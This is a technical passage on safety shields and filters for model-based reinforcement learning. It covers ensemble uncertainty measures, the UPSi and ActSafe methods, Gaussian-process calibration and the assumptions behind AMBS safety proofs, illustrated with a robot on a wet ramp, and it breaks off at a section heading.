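TS1 can also understate a danger that builds up gradually. Suppose one member predicts that the robot will slide 10 centimetres sideways at each step, the others predict no slide, and the edge is a metre away. Under TS∞, 20% of rollouts go over the edge by step 10. Under TS1, a rollout goes over only if it uses the member that predicts sliding in at least 10 of the 15 steps, which happens about once in 9,000 rollouts. A shield that samples from an ensemble should therefore generally keep one member per rollout.

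### Splitting the variance

Drawing a prediction from the ensemble involves picking a member at random and then sampling from its distribution. With $K$ members, the variance of the result is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2}_{\text{mean of the variances}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the members' means. The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the randomness that the members themselves predict. The second estimates epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from their disagreement.

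Suppose five members predict how far the robot will travel in the next second along a familiar corridor. Their means are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 metres, and each predicts a variance of 0.04. The average of the means is 1.0, so the squared deviations are 0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0, which average to 0.004. The total variance is $0.04 + 0.004 = 0.044$. About 9% of it comes from disagreement, so more data would remove little of the uncertainty.

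On the wet ramp, the means might be 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, with the same predicted variances. The average is still 1.0, but the variance of the means is now 0.16 and the total variance is 0.20, so disagreement accounts for 80% of the total. A shield that used only the average prediction would treat the ramp and the corridor the same.

### Measures of spread

The variance of the means is the most common measure of spread. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which gives 0.005 in the corridor instead of 0.004. They argue that with enough data this measure falls to zero even in a random environment, because all members converge on the same average outcome.

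Two simpler measures take a maximum over the ensemble. The maximum predicted variance, $\max_k \sigma_k^2$, mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. It may also rise on unfamiliar inputs, but the training loss does not make it do so reliably. The largest pairwise distance between means, $\max_{j,k}|\mu_j-\mu_k|$, captures epistemic uncertainty. It reacts strongly to a single outlying member, whose effect the variance of the means partly averages away.

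The Jensen–Rényi divergence compares whole distributions instead of means. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use it because they consider that the plain variance of ensemble predictions mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. If $p_k$ is the distribution that member $k$ predicts, the divergence is

$$D = H_\alpha\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\right)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H_\alpha(p_k), \qquad H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\int p(x)^\alpha\,dx.$$

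The Rényi entropy $H_\alpha$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula subtracts the members' average individual entropy from the entropy of their combined distribution, so the result is zero when all members predict the same distribution, however random that distribution is. For $\alpha=2$ and Gaussian members, this difference can be computed exactly without sampling.

The objection by Seo and colleagues applies fully to the total variance, which includes the predicted randomness. It applies less to the variance of the means, although random outcomes can also make the means differ when data is limited. The table gives the value of each measure for the two examples, using natural logarithms for the divergence.

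| Measure | Familiar corridor | Wet ramp | Uncertainty captured |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Total variance | 0.044 | 0.20 | Both |
| Variance of means | 0.004 | 0.16 | Epistemic |
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | Mainly aleatoric |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.2 | 1.2 | Epistemic |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence, $\alpha=2$ | 0.048 | 0.84 | Epistemic, relative to predicted randomness |

The divergence depends on how much the members' distributions overlap. If each member on the ramp predicted a variance of 1 instead of 0.04, the variance of the means would remain 0.16 but the divergence would fall from 0.84 to about 0.08. The divergence is therefore less sensitive to ordinary randomness, but a member that wrongly predicts a large variance can hide a real disagreement.

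### From an ensemble to a decision

Suppose four members of an ensemble predict that the robot will cross the ramp safely, and the fifth predicts that it will certainly crash. A shield that averages the members' predicted violation risks gets 20%, so it rejects the action at the 10% tolerance used in AMBS but would accept it at 25%. A shield that uses the highest risk predicted by any member gets 100% and rejects the action at any lower tolerance.

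The rules can also disagree at a 10% tolerance. If the fifth member predicts a crash in 40% of its rollouts, the average is 8%, so the averaging rule accepts the action while the worst-member rule still rejects it. Each member has less weight in the average as the ensemble grows, so one member in 20 that predicts a certain crash raises the average to only 5%. The worst-member rule tends to become stricter as the ensemble grows, because every extra member is another chance of a pessimistic prediction.

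An average risk of 20% also adds up differently over repeated crossings when it comes from disagreement. If the members are equally plausible hypotheses, there is a 20% chance that the ramp causes a crash every time and an 80% chance that it never does. Over ten crossings, the chance of at least one crash is still 20%. If each crossing instead carried an independent 20% risk, that chance would be 89%. The average risk on the first crossing is 20% in both cases, so it does not show which kind of risk the robot faces.

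A penalty provides a compromise between the average and the worst member. The shield accepts an action if

$$\bar p+\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(p_1,\dots,p_K)\leq\Delta,$$

where $p_k$ is the risk according to member $k$, $\bar p$ is the average, sd is the standard deviation across members and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. With $\lambda=0$, this is the average rule. With five members and $\lambda=2$, it is always at least as strict as the worst-member rule. In the ramp example, $0.2+2\times0.4=1$, the same as the worst member's estimate. A shield can also apply the penalty as a physical margin, by keeping the robot further from an edge when the members disagree about its position.

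Control engineers often use reachable sets instead of risk estimates. A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time. To account for disagreement, a shield can build a set large enough to contain every ensemble member's predictions and require that the set contain no unsafe states.

Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) present a related method, X-MPSC, in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. It uses a probabilistic ensemble to plan several trajectories. Each trajectory is surrounded by a tube of possible deviations and must satisfy the safety constraints. The method needed only previously recorded safe trajectories to start, and they report significantly fewer violations than with comparable reinforcement-learning methods. Adding a hand-written but inaccurate dynamics model to the ensemble reduced violations by up to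 an order of magnitude, possibly because that model's errors differed from those of the networks.

None of these rules helps when all members make the same mistake. If they all wrongly predict safety, the average and maximum predicted risk are low, and the predictions have no spread.

### UPSi: reachable tubes and a certainty constraint

In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier filters of this kind, including X-MPSC, handled uncertainty only heuristically. They are concerned about model exploitation, in which an optimiser finds a plan that looks safe only because the model is wrong about it. Their Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter (UPSi) therefore requires the plan to stay where the ensemble's models agree.

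UPSi is a predictive safety filter. Before each step, it plans a sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the agent proposed. If the agent proposes $a$ and the plan is $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$, UPSi minimises $\|a-u_0\|^2$ under three conditions. The predicted states and actions must stay within their limits, the ensemble must be sufficiently certain of its predictions throughout the plan, and the plan must end in a terminal set, where a controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. This last condition guards against dangers beyond the planning horizon. After the first action, UPSi observes the new state and plans again.

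The certainty condition compares the two kinds of variance. Let $\bar\Sigma$ be the aleatoric variance and $\hat\Sigma$ the variance of the members' means. Then

$$G=\bar\Sigma(\bar\Sigma+\hat\Sigma)^{-1}$$

is the share of the variance that is aleatoric, and its average over the state variables must be at least a threshold $\xi$. In the familiar corridor, this share is $0.04/0.044\approx0.91$. On the wet ramp, it is $0.04/0.20=0.20$. A threshold of 0.9, which Frauenknecht and colleagues used in two of their three tasks, would allow the corridor and exclude the ramp.

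The filter then builds a tube of ellipsoids around the planned path. The tube starts with no width at the current state. At each step, UPSi moves the centre according to the ensemble's average dynamics, stretches or shrinks the ellipsoid as those dynamics would, and enlarges it to cover new noise and the error from approximating curved dynamics with a straight line. If $P_n$ is the ellipsoid's shape after $n$ steps, the update is

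$$Q_{n+1}=(1+\beta^{-1})FP_nF^\top+(1+\beta)\,\epsilon\bar\Sigma,$$

$$P_{n+1}=(1+\tau^{-1})Q_{n+1}+(1+\tau)\,e_{\max}^2 I.$$

Here, $F$ describes how a small deviation grows or shrinks in one step, $\epsilon$ bounds the noise, and $e_{\max}$ bounds the approximation error. The factors $\beta$ and $\tau$ make one ellipsoid large enough to contain the sum of two others.

The tube therefore covers only aleatoric variance and the approximation error, and need not contain all members' predictions. Disagreement enters through the certainty condition instead. This keeps the tube from widening as disagreement grows, which could quickly make it too wide to plan with. Including aleatoric variance in the tube also guards against a weakness of $G$. A wrongly large predicted variance can make the ensemble look certain, but it also widens the tube, which makes the safety limits harder to satisfy.

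### How rigorous is UPSi?

The central theorem states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. The theorem assumes that, wherever the ensemble counts as certain, each member's average prediction has negligible bias and its predicted noise is at least as large as the real noise. It also assumes that the dynamics are smooth and that the bounds on noise and smoothness are known. The step from these assumptions to the tube is rigorous, but it remains an assumption that agreement between networks means accuracy. Frauenknecht and colleagues base that assumption on their earlier experiments and on the networks having enough capacity.

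With further assumptions, they prove that UPSi will always find a safe plan if it starts with one. One of these assumptions is that training never increases the noise estimates or removes a situation from the certain set. Retraining a neural network on new data can violate this, because the network may get worse on some inputs while it improves on others.

To test the tube, they trained an ensemble on 30,000 simulated rollouts of Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and then simulated 100,000 trajectories from one starting state. All of them stayed inside the tube. This supports the derivation, but they gave the method the correct noise and smoothness bounds and trained the ensemble on enough data to make it highly accurate. They did not test whether low disagreement can identify an accurate model.

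The reinforcement-learning experiments used a simpler version because the bounds that the rigorous method needs are often unknown in practice. The simpler version adds variances at each step instead of worst-case deviations. In one dimension, with equal noise at every step and no growth or approximation error, the tube after ten steps would be ten times as wide as after one step with the rigorous method, but only about 3.2 times as wide with the simpler one. The simpler version also checks certainty only along the centre of the tube and lets the optimiser violate constraints for a large penalty. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that these simplifications invalidate the formal guarantees.

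They tested this version on Pendulum, Cartpole and a simulated drone that had to keep its roll and pitch within 10 degrees, with eight random seeds per task. UPSi earned returns similar to an unshielded agent's and had fewer violations during training than X-MPSC, especially on Cartpole and the drone. The table compares the two filters' behavior, with ranges across seeds.

| Measure | Filter | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
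|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training steps without a valid plan | UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| | X-MPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation | UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| | X-MPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Planning time in training, seconds | UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.68 | 10.0–25.8 |
| | X-MPSC | 0.25–0.96 | 0.41–9.05 | 4.7–37.2 |

UPSi intervened more often and found valid plans more often. Many of its changes may have been small, since it looks for the action closest to the agent's. Frauenknecht and colleagues think X-MPSC did worse in the larger tasks because nothing prevents it from exploiting model errors. That is plausible, but they don't report testing UPSi without the certainty condition, so it is unclear how much that condition contributed. They also tuned UPSi's settings with a search, but ran X-MPSC with the settings its developers had reported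 as best.

When UPSi cannot find a plan, it continues with the last valid one. Once that runs out, the agent's own action goes ahead unchecked. Planning can also be slow. UPSi can control the pendulum up to 25 times a second, but it needs at least 10 seconds per action for the drone, whose state has only 12 variables. A filter that depends on agreement also needs a region where the models already agree before it can begin. Training on the drone started from 65,536 data points and then ran for about 102,000 steps.

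### A small ensemble on one world model

UPSi works with a few physical quantities such as angles and speeds. A robot that relies on camera images needs a latent world model, and an ensemble of five would require training an image encoder, a recurrent model and a decoder for each. Their latent states would also not be directly comparable, because each model learns its own representation, and two models that fully agree about what will happen could represent the same situation with completely different numbers.

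Sekar and colleagues avoid both problems in Plan2Explore, an agent with a single RSSM and an ensemble of five small networks. Each network has two hidden layers, takes the RSSM's latent state and an action, and predicts the encoder's features for the next image, a vector of 1,024 numbers. The networks learn from the same stored experience as the world model. Because they share inputs and targets, their predictions are directly comparable, and the disagreement is the variance of their means.

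An imagined rollout then passes through the world model only once. At each step, the five networks predict what comes next, the algorithm records their disagreement, and the RSSM moves on to the next latent state. The small networks never produce a long rollout themselves, so training can process all time steps in parallel. Sekar and colleagues report that the ensemble adds little computation.

Plan2Explore uses disagreement in the opposite way to a shield, rewarding the agent for reaching states where the networks disagree so that it collects informative data. After exploring without any task reward, the agent could solve many image-based control tasks using its learned model, almost matching a Dreamer agent that had received rewards throughout. This is evidence that latent disagreement can lead an agent to useful data. But a shield must also decide how much disagreement is too much, and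 the raw values have no natural scale. Sekar and colleagues multiplied them by 10,000 to obtain a useful reward.

A shield can turn the reward into a penalty or set a limit on disagreement. Seo and colleagues set a limit, using a separate ensemble that predicts the next latent state of a frozen world model.

The saving in computation makes disagreement a less reliable warning. The five networks are compared only on single steps, starting from latent states that the same RSSM produced. If the RSSM wrongly predicts that the robot has left the wet ramp and returned to a familiar corridor, the networks may agree about every step that follows. They also share one encoder, so if it discards the sheen of a wet floor, all five can agree and fail to flag the hazard.

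## What has been proved about these shields, and what do the proofs assume?

Two kinds of theorem connect a learned model's risk estimates with safety in the real environment. Goodall and Belardinelli proved the first kind for AMBS, assuming that the learned model is almost exactly right in every state. The second kind allows the model to be wrong, as long as its error always stays within its uncertainty estimate. Gaussian processes can satisfy that condition if the real dynamics are smooth enough, but the spread of a neural-network ensemble has no such guarantee.

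### Sampling from the true dynamics

Suppose first that a shield could sample futures from the real environment. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the next $n$ steps contain no unsafe state, and let $\tilde\mu$ be the share of $m$ independent rollouts that pass this test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\left(|\tilde\mu-\mu|\geq\epsilon\right)\leq 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

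Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m\geq\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With that many rollouts, the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability with probability at least $1-\delta$. The size of the environment does not appear in the formula, because each rollout contributes only a pass or a fail. A robot with a camera therefore needs no more rollouts than an agent in a small grid. Halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the number of rollouts, but making $\delta$ ten times smaller adds only about 142 at $\epsilon=0.09$, the value used in the Atari experiments.

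### Adding the error of a learned model

A real shield samples from its model, so the proof also has to limit the difference between the model and the environment. It measures this difference by the total variation distance, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{TV}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If a robot's wheels slip on 5% of steps and the model predicts 2%, the distance is 0.03.

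The next step is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. Suppose the distance between the real and predicted next-state distributions is at most $\alpha$ in every state. One can then run the two systems side by side with shared randomness, so that at each step they separate with probability at most $\alpha$. Until they separate, they pass through the same states, and a rollout that never separates gets the same verdict in both. The chance of separation within $n$ steps is at most $n\alpha$, so

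$$|\mu-\hat\mu|\leq n\alpha,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the probability of safety under the model. The limit grows with the horizon. An error of 1% per step can change the estimated risk by up to 26 percentage points over 30 steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli divide the total allowance $\epsilon$ equally between the model and the sampling. Replacing $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon/2$ in the earlier formula gives

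$$m\geq\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

which is four times as many rollouts. The model's half of the allowance requires $n\alpha\leq\epsilon/2$, or $\alpha\leq\epsilon/(2n)$.

The 2023 theorem states the weaker condition $\alpha\leq\epsilon/n$, which allows $\alpha\$ to be twice as large as the proof permits under its definition of distance. For example, let $\epsilon=0.09$ and $n=30$, and suppose the real system fails with probability 0.003 at each step while the model predicts that it never fails. The distance is then exactly $\epsilon/n=0.003$. But over 30 steps, the real probability of failure is 8.6%, almost double the 4.5% that the proof allows for model error.

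Goodall and Belardinelli use the right constant in their later version for continuous environments. They require the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions to be at most $\epsilon^2/(2n^2)$. By Pinsker's inequality, $D_{TV}\leq\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, the total variation distance is then at most $\epsilon/(2n)$.

### The bounds at the Atari settings

The Atari experiments used $\epsilon=0.09$, $n=30$ and $m=512$. The table gives the number of rollouts the theorems require for a 1% failure probability and the failure probability they guarantee with 512 rollouts.

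| | True dynamics | Learned model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rollouts needed for $\delta=0.01$ | 328 | 1,309 |
| $\delta$ with 512 rollouts | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

By the theorem for learned models, an estimate could therefore be off by more than 0.09 in a quarter of all checks. Goodall and Belardinelli instead list $\delta=0.01$ for these settings, citing a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety. A one-sided bound removes the factor of 2 from the logarithm, but that alone lowers $\delta$ only to 0.13. Reaching 0.01 would also require giving most of the 0.09 error allowance to sampling, which would leave about 0.023 for the model instead of 0.045.

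Hoeffding's inequality is very loose when nearly all rollouts pass. The shield accepts an action only if at most 5 of the 512 rollouts fail. If the model's true failure rate were 5.5%, this would happen less than one time in ten million. An accepted action therefore almost certainly has a failure rate below 5.5% under the model, and adding 4.5 points for model error keeps the total under the 10% tolerance. Sampling error is a minor concern at these settings, provided the model is as accurate as the theorem requires.

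That requirement is strict. The one-step distance can be at most 0.0015, or 0.003 under the condition published in 2023, and the KL divergence can be at most $4.5\times10^{-6}$. If the robot's real slip rate is 5%, the model's estimate has to be between 4.85% and 5.15%. For two Gaussian distributions with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the KL divergence is the squared difference between the means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the predicted mean has to be within 0.3% of a standard deviation of the true mean. In the earlier example of a familiar corridor, the distance travelled in a second had a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, so the predicted mean can be off by at most 0.6 millimetres.

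The condition can also fail when the model's mistakes are harmless. Total variation depends on how much two distributions overlap, not on how far apart their outcomes are. In an environment with no randomness, a model that places the robot one millimetre too far to the left is at the maximum distance of 1 from the true distribution, even if the robot is in the middle of an empty hall.

DreamerV3 is not trained to reach anything near this precision. It uses "free bits", which stops penalising the divergence between the prior and the posterior once it falls below a set floor. With a floor of 1 nat (the unit of divergence under natural logarithms), the penalty would stop while the divergence was still more than 200,000 times the permitted value. The divergence could fall further for other reasons, but this part of the loss would no longer reduce it.

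The formulas also leave out errors in the cost head and the critics, because they assume rollouts of the full 30 steps with correct safety labels. $\delta$ applies to a single check, so an agent that makes 10 million checks at $\delta=0.01$ could have 100,000 estimates outside the allowance without contradicting the theorem.

### Average error and worst-case error

Even a much more accurate model might not meet the theorem's assumption, because the theorem needs a small error in every state, while training reduces the average error over the states in the agent's stored experience. Suppose a model is perfect in 999 of every 1,000 recorded states and completely wrong in the other one. Its average distance from the real dynamics is 0.001, below the permitted 0.0015, yet in that one state it can predict safety when a crash is certain. The average also leaves out any state the agent has never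 visited.

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the assumption is strong and may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space. They suggest that accuracy in the safety-relevant part might be enough. The side-by-side argument supports restricting the assumption this way, since only states the system can reach within $n$ steps affect the result. But the safety-relevant part includes the states just before an accident, where a working shield keeps the agent from collecting data.

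### How many visits would be enough?

In an environment with finitely many states, one can at least calculate how much data would satisfy the condition. The simplest model counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and uses those frequencies as probabilities. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the one-step error in a given state is at most $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the agent has tried each relevant action there at least

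$$m\geq\frac{|S|^2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}$$

times. Here, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. In a grid where only four next states are possible from any cell, 4 can replace $|S|$.

With five actions, $\alpha=0.003$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives

$$\frac{16}{0.000009}\times\ln 800\approx 11.9\text{ million}$$

visits for each state–action pair. The stricter value of $\alpha=0.0015$ raises this to about 48 million. For comparison, each agent in the Atari experiments had 10 million interactions in total. The theorem counts an action as relevant if the policy picks it with a probability of at least 0.00015. An agent would have to enter a single cell about 80 billion times to try such a rare action often enough.

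This bound is conservative because it controls the error in each next-state probability separately. A sharper analysis reduces the number of samples needed per state–action pair at $\alpha=0.003$ to below a million. That might be feasible in a small simulated grid, but a physical robot that takes one action per second would need more than a week to collect them for each pair. Goodall and Belardinelli left an experimental check of the tabular result to future work.

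### From latent states to real states

An agent that sees only camera images doesn't know the underlying state, so both AMBS papers transfer the condition to the model's latent states. They use the data-processing inequality, by which processing two distributions in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart. If the latent state determines everything the history reveals about the real state, the error in predicting real states is no larger than the error in predicting latent states. Training DreamerV3 to bring its prior closer to its posterior then reduces an upper bound on the error in predicting real states.

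The premise is hard to check, and the training loss alone is not enough to establish it. The divergence between prior and posterior can be zero because the model predicts the next image perfectly, or because the encoder ignores the part of the image that is hard to predict, such as the sheen of a wet floor. The reconstruction loss penalizes such omissions, but leaving out a faint sheen adds little to that loss.

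### What happens after an override?

If the model meets all these conditions and the shield accepts an action, the theorem limits the probability of a violation over the next $n$ steps, assuming the task policy stays in control. When the shield rejects an action, the learned backup policy takes over, and Goodall and Belardinelli promise safety only if that policy has converged. They give no bound on how long convergence takes. In the original AMBS paper, they say there are few guarantees early in training, when every component is still new.

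Convergence may not be enough either, because the backup policy inherits the errors of the model it trained in, and in some states even a perfect policy cannot prevent an accident. If a robot is already sliding towards the edge of a loading dock, the shield can reject the next action and still have no safe action to replace it with. The classical shield avoids this by keeping the system inside the winning region, where a safe action always exists, but AMBS has no such region.

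A poor backup policy can also undermine the guarantee for accepted actions. Suppose the shield accepts an action because the task policy has a 97% chance of crossing a ramp safely. Halfway across, a false alarm triggers a backup policy that brakes hard and makes the robot skid. The 97% estimate was correct for the task policy, but the robot did not follow that policy all the way across.

### Assuming a calibrated model

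The AMBS theorem uses one fixed limit on the model's error, and the shield cannot tell whether that limit holds where it is about to act. The second kind of proof lets the permitted error vary from place to place, using the uncertainty that the model itself computes. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, write the real dynamics as an unknown function $f^*$ plus random noise. After $n$ episodes, the model gives a prediction $\mu_n(z)$ and an epistemic standard deviation $\sigma_n(z)$ for each combination $z$ of state and action. The model is well calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

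$$|\mu_{n,j}(z)-f_j^*(z)|\leq\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

for every $z$, every state variable $j$ and every episode $n$. The factor $\beta_n$ converts a standard deviation into a guaranteed limit.

This property is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which concerns only average frequencies in one kind of situation. The inequality above has to hold everywhere at once, including in places the agent has never visited. The model's predictions can be poor in an unvisited corridor, for example, as long as $\sigma_n$ is large enough there to reflect that.

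### How a Gaussian process can supply the factor

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel $k(x,x')$, which sets how closely the function's values at two inputs are related. With a typical kernel, nearby inputs have similar values and distant ones are almost unrelated. After some observations, the variance at a new input $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x),$$

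where $\mathbf{k}(x)$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and the recorded inputs, $\mathbf{K}$ contains those between the recorded inputs, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance. The observed outcomes do not appear, so the uncertainty depends only on where the data lie. Far from all data, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ is close to zero and the variance returns to its initial value, $k(x,x)$.

To get from this variance to a limit on the error, the proof needs an assumption about the real dynamics. Each kernel defines a family of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and a norm that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. As and colleagues assume that the real dynamics belong to this family and have a norm of at most $B$. If the observations contain no noise, $\sigma(x)$ is exactly how far a function of norm 1 can rise at $x$ while being zero at every recorded input. The prediction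 error is itself such a function and its norm is at most $B$, so

$$|f^*(x)-\mu(x)|\leq B\,\sigma(x),$$

and $\beta=B$ is enough. With noisy observations, $\beta_n$ must also cover the chance that noise has misled the model, and it grows as the episodes accumulate.

Suppose a Gaussian process predicts how many centimetres a robot will slip sideways at each point in a corridor. Its squared-exponential kernel has a length scale of 1 metre, its initial standard deviation is 1 centimetre, and $B=2$. After one noise-free measurement, the standard deviation 10 centimetres away is 0.10 centimetres, so the error there is at most 0.2 centimetres. The limit is 1.6 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre, and at 3 metres it is back to almost 2 centimetres. A shield could use these limits directly, for example by keeping the robot that much further from an edge.

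The guarantee depends on the kernel being suitable and $B$ being large enough. If the real norm is 10 instead of 2, the correct limits are five times as wide, and the mistake may not show up in a few measurements. Some realistic dynamics have no finite norm. With a continuous kernel, every function in the family is continuous, so a floor that changes from dry to wet at a sharp line violates the assumption for any value of $B$. Impacts and sudden losses of grip cause the same problem.

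In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues used models of this kind for safe reinforcement learning. They defined safety as Lyapunov stability, meaning that an energy-like quantity keeps falling until the system settles. In 2018, Koller and colleagues combined a learned model with model-predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions, takes the first and plans again. As and colleagues object that the 2017 method needs a simulator that can generate transitions on request. They say the 2018 approach guarantees safety during learning but not a near-optimal policy, and that it takes a lot of computation to run in real time.

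### Why an ensemble cannot

If we substitute the spread of an ensemble for $\sigma$, there may be no value of $\beta$ that makes the inequality true. When all members share a mistake, the spread can be zero, and the margin is then zero for any $\beta$. If the spread is small but positive, the $\beta$ needed to cover the error can make the margin far too wide elsewhere. Suppose the members' predictions on a wet ramp have a standard deviation of half a centimetre and are all about 50 centimetres off. Covering that error takes $\beta=100$. In the familiar corridor, where the earlier example had a spread of about 6 centimetres, the same $\beta$ would give a margin of more than 6 metres.

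A Gaussian process avoids this because its variance formula and the assumption about $f^*$ use the same kernel. The spread among separately trained networks depends on their starting weights, their data samples and the course of training, so nothing equivalent ties it to their error. As and colleagues mention that neural networks can be recalibrated on further data. That can correct the frequencies for situations like those in the data, but it doesn't provide an error limit that holds everywhere. UPSi's proof therefore has to assume that networks are accurate when they agree.

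### H-UCRL: planning with the most favourable error

A calibrated model describes a whole set of plausible environments, and an algorithm can choose which of them to plan for. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020), by Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, introduced H-UCRL, which plans for the most favourable one. At each step, the next state can be

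$$s'=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta,$$

where each component of $\eta$ lies between −1 and 1. If the model predicts that the robot will travel 1 metre with $\sigma=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, any distance from 0.8 to 1.2 metres is plausible. The planner chooses $\eta$ as well as the action, as if it could control its own luck.

This turns a search over infinitely many environments into an ordinary planning problem with more controls. With $q$ action variables and $p$ state variables, the planner chooses $q+p$ numbers at each step, so for a vehicle with two controls and six state variables it chooses eight. Existing planning methods can handle optimistic exploration with little change.

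Optimism is useful for learning because acting on it corrects its errors. If the predicted outcome occurs, the agent collects the reward, and if it doesn't, the new data reduce $\sigma$ and the agent stops expecting it. The same rule is dangerous in a safety check, because the agent would assume that an unfamiliar ramp has excellent grip until it slid off. The check has to choose the worst $\eta$ instead.

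It also has to find that worst case reliably. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes an implementation of H-UCRL that draws random values of $\eta$ at each step and keeps the next state with the highest reward. Missing the best outcome only slows exploration a little, but a safety check that searched for the worst outcome this way could miss a danger, especially with many state variables, because few random draws come close to the worst combination.

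### ActSafe: optimistic exploration, pessimistic safety

ActSafe explores optimistically where the model is uncertain, but only with policies that are safe in the worst plausible environment. It chooses a safe policy before each episode instead of overriding single actions, so it is not a shield in the strict sense. As and colleagues prefer this approach because safety filters can make exploration arbitrarily bad, which rules out any guarantee of eventually finding a good policy.

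Safety here means that the expected total cost of an episode, $J_c$, is at most a limit $d$. Let $\mathcal{M}_n$ be the set of environments that remain plausible after $n$ episodes. The pessimistic cost of a policy $\pi$ is

$$P_n(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}J_c(\pi,f).$$

ActSafe begins with at least one policy that is known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or from recorded demonstrations. It adds a new policy $\pi$ to the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

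$$P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\leq d,$$

where $D$ is an upper limit on how much the change of policy can raise the cost. In each episode of the first stage, the agent runs the safe policy that should pass through the most uncertain states and actions. The data shrink the uncertainty, pessimistic costs fall and more policies qualify. In the second stage, the agent uses the safe set to pursue reward.

The robot might begin with a policy that stays on the dry floor and passes slowly beside the wet ramp. What it learns about grip there can expand its safe set to include a policy that drives a little way onto the ramp. An agent that only pursued reward might never collect this information, because no policy in its initial safe set earns more for going near the ramp.

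The proof of safety takes one line for each new policy:

$$J_c(\pi)\leq J_c(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\leq P_n(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\leq d.$$

The first inequality holds because $D$ is defined as an upper limit. The second holds because the real environment is in $\mathcal{M}_n$, so the worst plausible cost is at least as high as the real cost. The third is the admission rule. Since the first policies are safe by assumption, every later one is safe too. The result holds for all episodes together with probability at least $1-\delta$, whereas the $\delta$ in the AMBS theorem applies to each check separately.

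The guarantee limits expected cost, so individual violations remain possible. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and $d=0.1$, the chance of any violation in an episode is at most 10%, because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. Over 1,000 episodes, the theorem allows up to 100 unsafe steps on average.

### What the theorem costs

Besides the bounded norm, the proof assumes that the dynamics and the cost cannot change abruptly, that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance, and that the cost function is known, which rules out label error.

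A second part of the theorem is that ActSafe eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by safe expansion. It may never reach a better policy that is separated from these by unsafe ones. The number of episodes needed is finite but can be very large, because the bound contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling that length multiplies this term by 64.

The admission rule is also extremely cautious. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, the maximum cost is 1 per step, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and changing an action moves the next state by at most the same amount. Then $D$ is guaranteed to stay below 0.1 only if the new policy's actions differ from the old one's by no more than about two millionths. Expansion through changes that small would be far too slow to be practical.

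As and colleagues acknowledge that the full algorithm is hard to implement with continuous states and actions. Their practical version drops $D$ and searches directly for a policy whose worst plausible cost is at most $d$. If the model is calibrated and the search is exact, this policy would still be safe, because the real environment is among those it was checked against. However, the search for the worst case is approximate and uses a method from offline reinforcement learning.

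### Experiments with ActSafe

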